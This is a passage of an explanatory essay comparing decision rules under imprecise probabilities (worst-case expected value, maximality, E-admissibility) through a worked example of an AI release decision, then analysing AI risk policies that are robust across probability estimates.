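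They can still give different advice. In an example adapted from Schervish and colleagues, a regulator must decide whether to allow a full release of a new AI model whose safeguards might fail under attack, allow a staged release to a few vetted users, or hold the model. A program gives "the safeguards fail" a score of 0.5. The true probability is the score raised to some power between 1/2 and 2, so it lies between 0.25 and about 0.71. The values below are measured from the worst outcome.

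| Option | Value if safeguards fail | Value if they work | Expected value at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Hold | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Staged release | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Worst-case expected value favours the staged release, which is sure to be worth 4, while the other two could be worth as little as 2.9 and 2.5. Maximality allows all three, because no option beats another across the whole range. E-admissibility rules out the staged release because it is never the best choice. At every probability, either full release or holding is worth at least 5.

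The main objection to the worst-case rule is that it violates the independence principle of expected utility, under which a coin toss between two options can't be better than both. If the regulator tosses a coin to choose between full release and holding, and follows the result, the expected value is 5 whatever the probability of failure. Under the rule, this plan is better than full release, holding or a staged release. But once the coin has landed on "hold", the worst case is 2.5, and a regulator following the rule would switch to the staged release, which gives 4. The same happens if the coin lands on "release". A regulator who follows the rule at each step therefore always ends up with 4, although the plan had an expected value of 5 under every admissible probability. Schervish and colleagues call this kind of conflict sequential incoherence.

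The worst-case rule also depends heavily on the highest probability in the set. If the review body knows only that harm is less likely than safety, that probability is one half. Under the rule, the body must then hold every system for which the possible loss from harm is more than twice the loss from holding it, even if every member thinks harm is extremely unlikely. Narrowing the set would prevent this, but the body would need a reason to exclude the high probabilities, and the ranking doesn't provide one.

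Maximality, by contrast, excludes too little. At every admissible probability, either full release or holding is better than the staged release. But maximality compares options in pairs, and neither alternative is better across the whole range, so it allows the staged release. If the coin toss is available, maximality rejects the staged release too, because the toss is better by 1 at every probability. Few regulators would want to defend a coin toss in public, however. Schervish and colleagues report a theorem by Peter Walley that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when people can mix their options freely and the set of probabilities includes its boundary.

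E-admissibility doesn't rank the options it keeps. It allows both full release and holding, which are opposite policies, so it doesn't settle the regulator's main question. It also excludes the only option with a secure result, which many cautious people would choose. Isaac Levi, who proposed the rule and co-wrote the paper, adds tests for the remaining options, such as how secure they are. If the regulator measures security by the lowest expected value, full release scores higher, 2.9 to 2.5, though a slightly wider range of probabilities could reverse that result.

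These rules are most useful when they agree. If the program had scored the safeguards' failure at 0.9, the admissible probabilities would run from 0.81 to about 0.95. Holding would then be worth at least 8.1 and the other options at most 4, so holding would be the best choice under all three rules.

### Policies that work across the range

A government can also look for policies that don't depend on the disputed number. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

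A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also suggested that policies should have to help on balance whether the risk is high or negligible.

To compare these conditions, suppose that a policy has side benefits B, costs C and removes a fraction r of a catastrophe's probability p, and that the catastrophe would cause a loss L. Compared with doing nothing, its expected value is

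B − C + p × r × L.

This is linear in p, so a policy that does good at both ends of a range of estimates does good everywhere in between. If the side benefits exceed the costs and the policy never makes a catastrophe more likely, it does good at every probability, and the reader's condition adds nothing. The condition does matter for policies that might increase the risk, for which r is negative. For example, a policy with a net side benefit of 0.5 and an r of −0.02, which makes a catastrophe with a loss of 100 slightly more likely, would do good only if p were below 0.25.

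A measure can do some good at every probability without being the best choice. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100. Better computer security at AI laboratories costs 1, has side benefits of 1.5 and removes 10 percent of the risk. A restriction on development costs 5, has no side benefits and removes 60 percent of the risk.

| Probability without either policy | Net value of security | Net value of restriction |
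|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | −4.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 13 |

The security policy passes both Narayanan and Kapoor's test and the reader's. But if the government can adopt only one of these policies, the restriction is better whenever the probability is above 0.11. A government that considered only policies that are good across the whole range would rule out the restriction, and if the true probability were 0.3, that government would give up an expected gain of 9.5.

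Governments can usually adopt more than one policy, so they can begin with those that do good at every probability and decide on the rest separately. With the security policy in place, the remaining risk is 0.9p, and the restriction is worth adding if 0.6 × 0.9p × 100 is more than 5, that is, if p is above about 0.093. That decision still needs a threshold and an estimate, but governments can postpone it while they look for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence, which would make postponing less dangerous. They also acknowledge that once there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. A government that waits should therefore take into account the chance that it will act too late, and it has no record for estimating that probability either.
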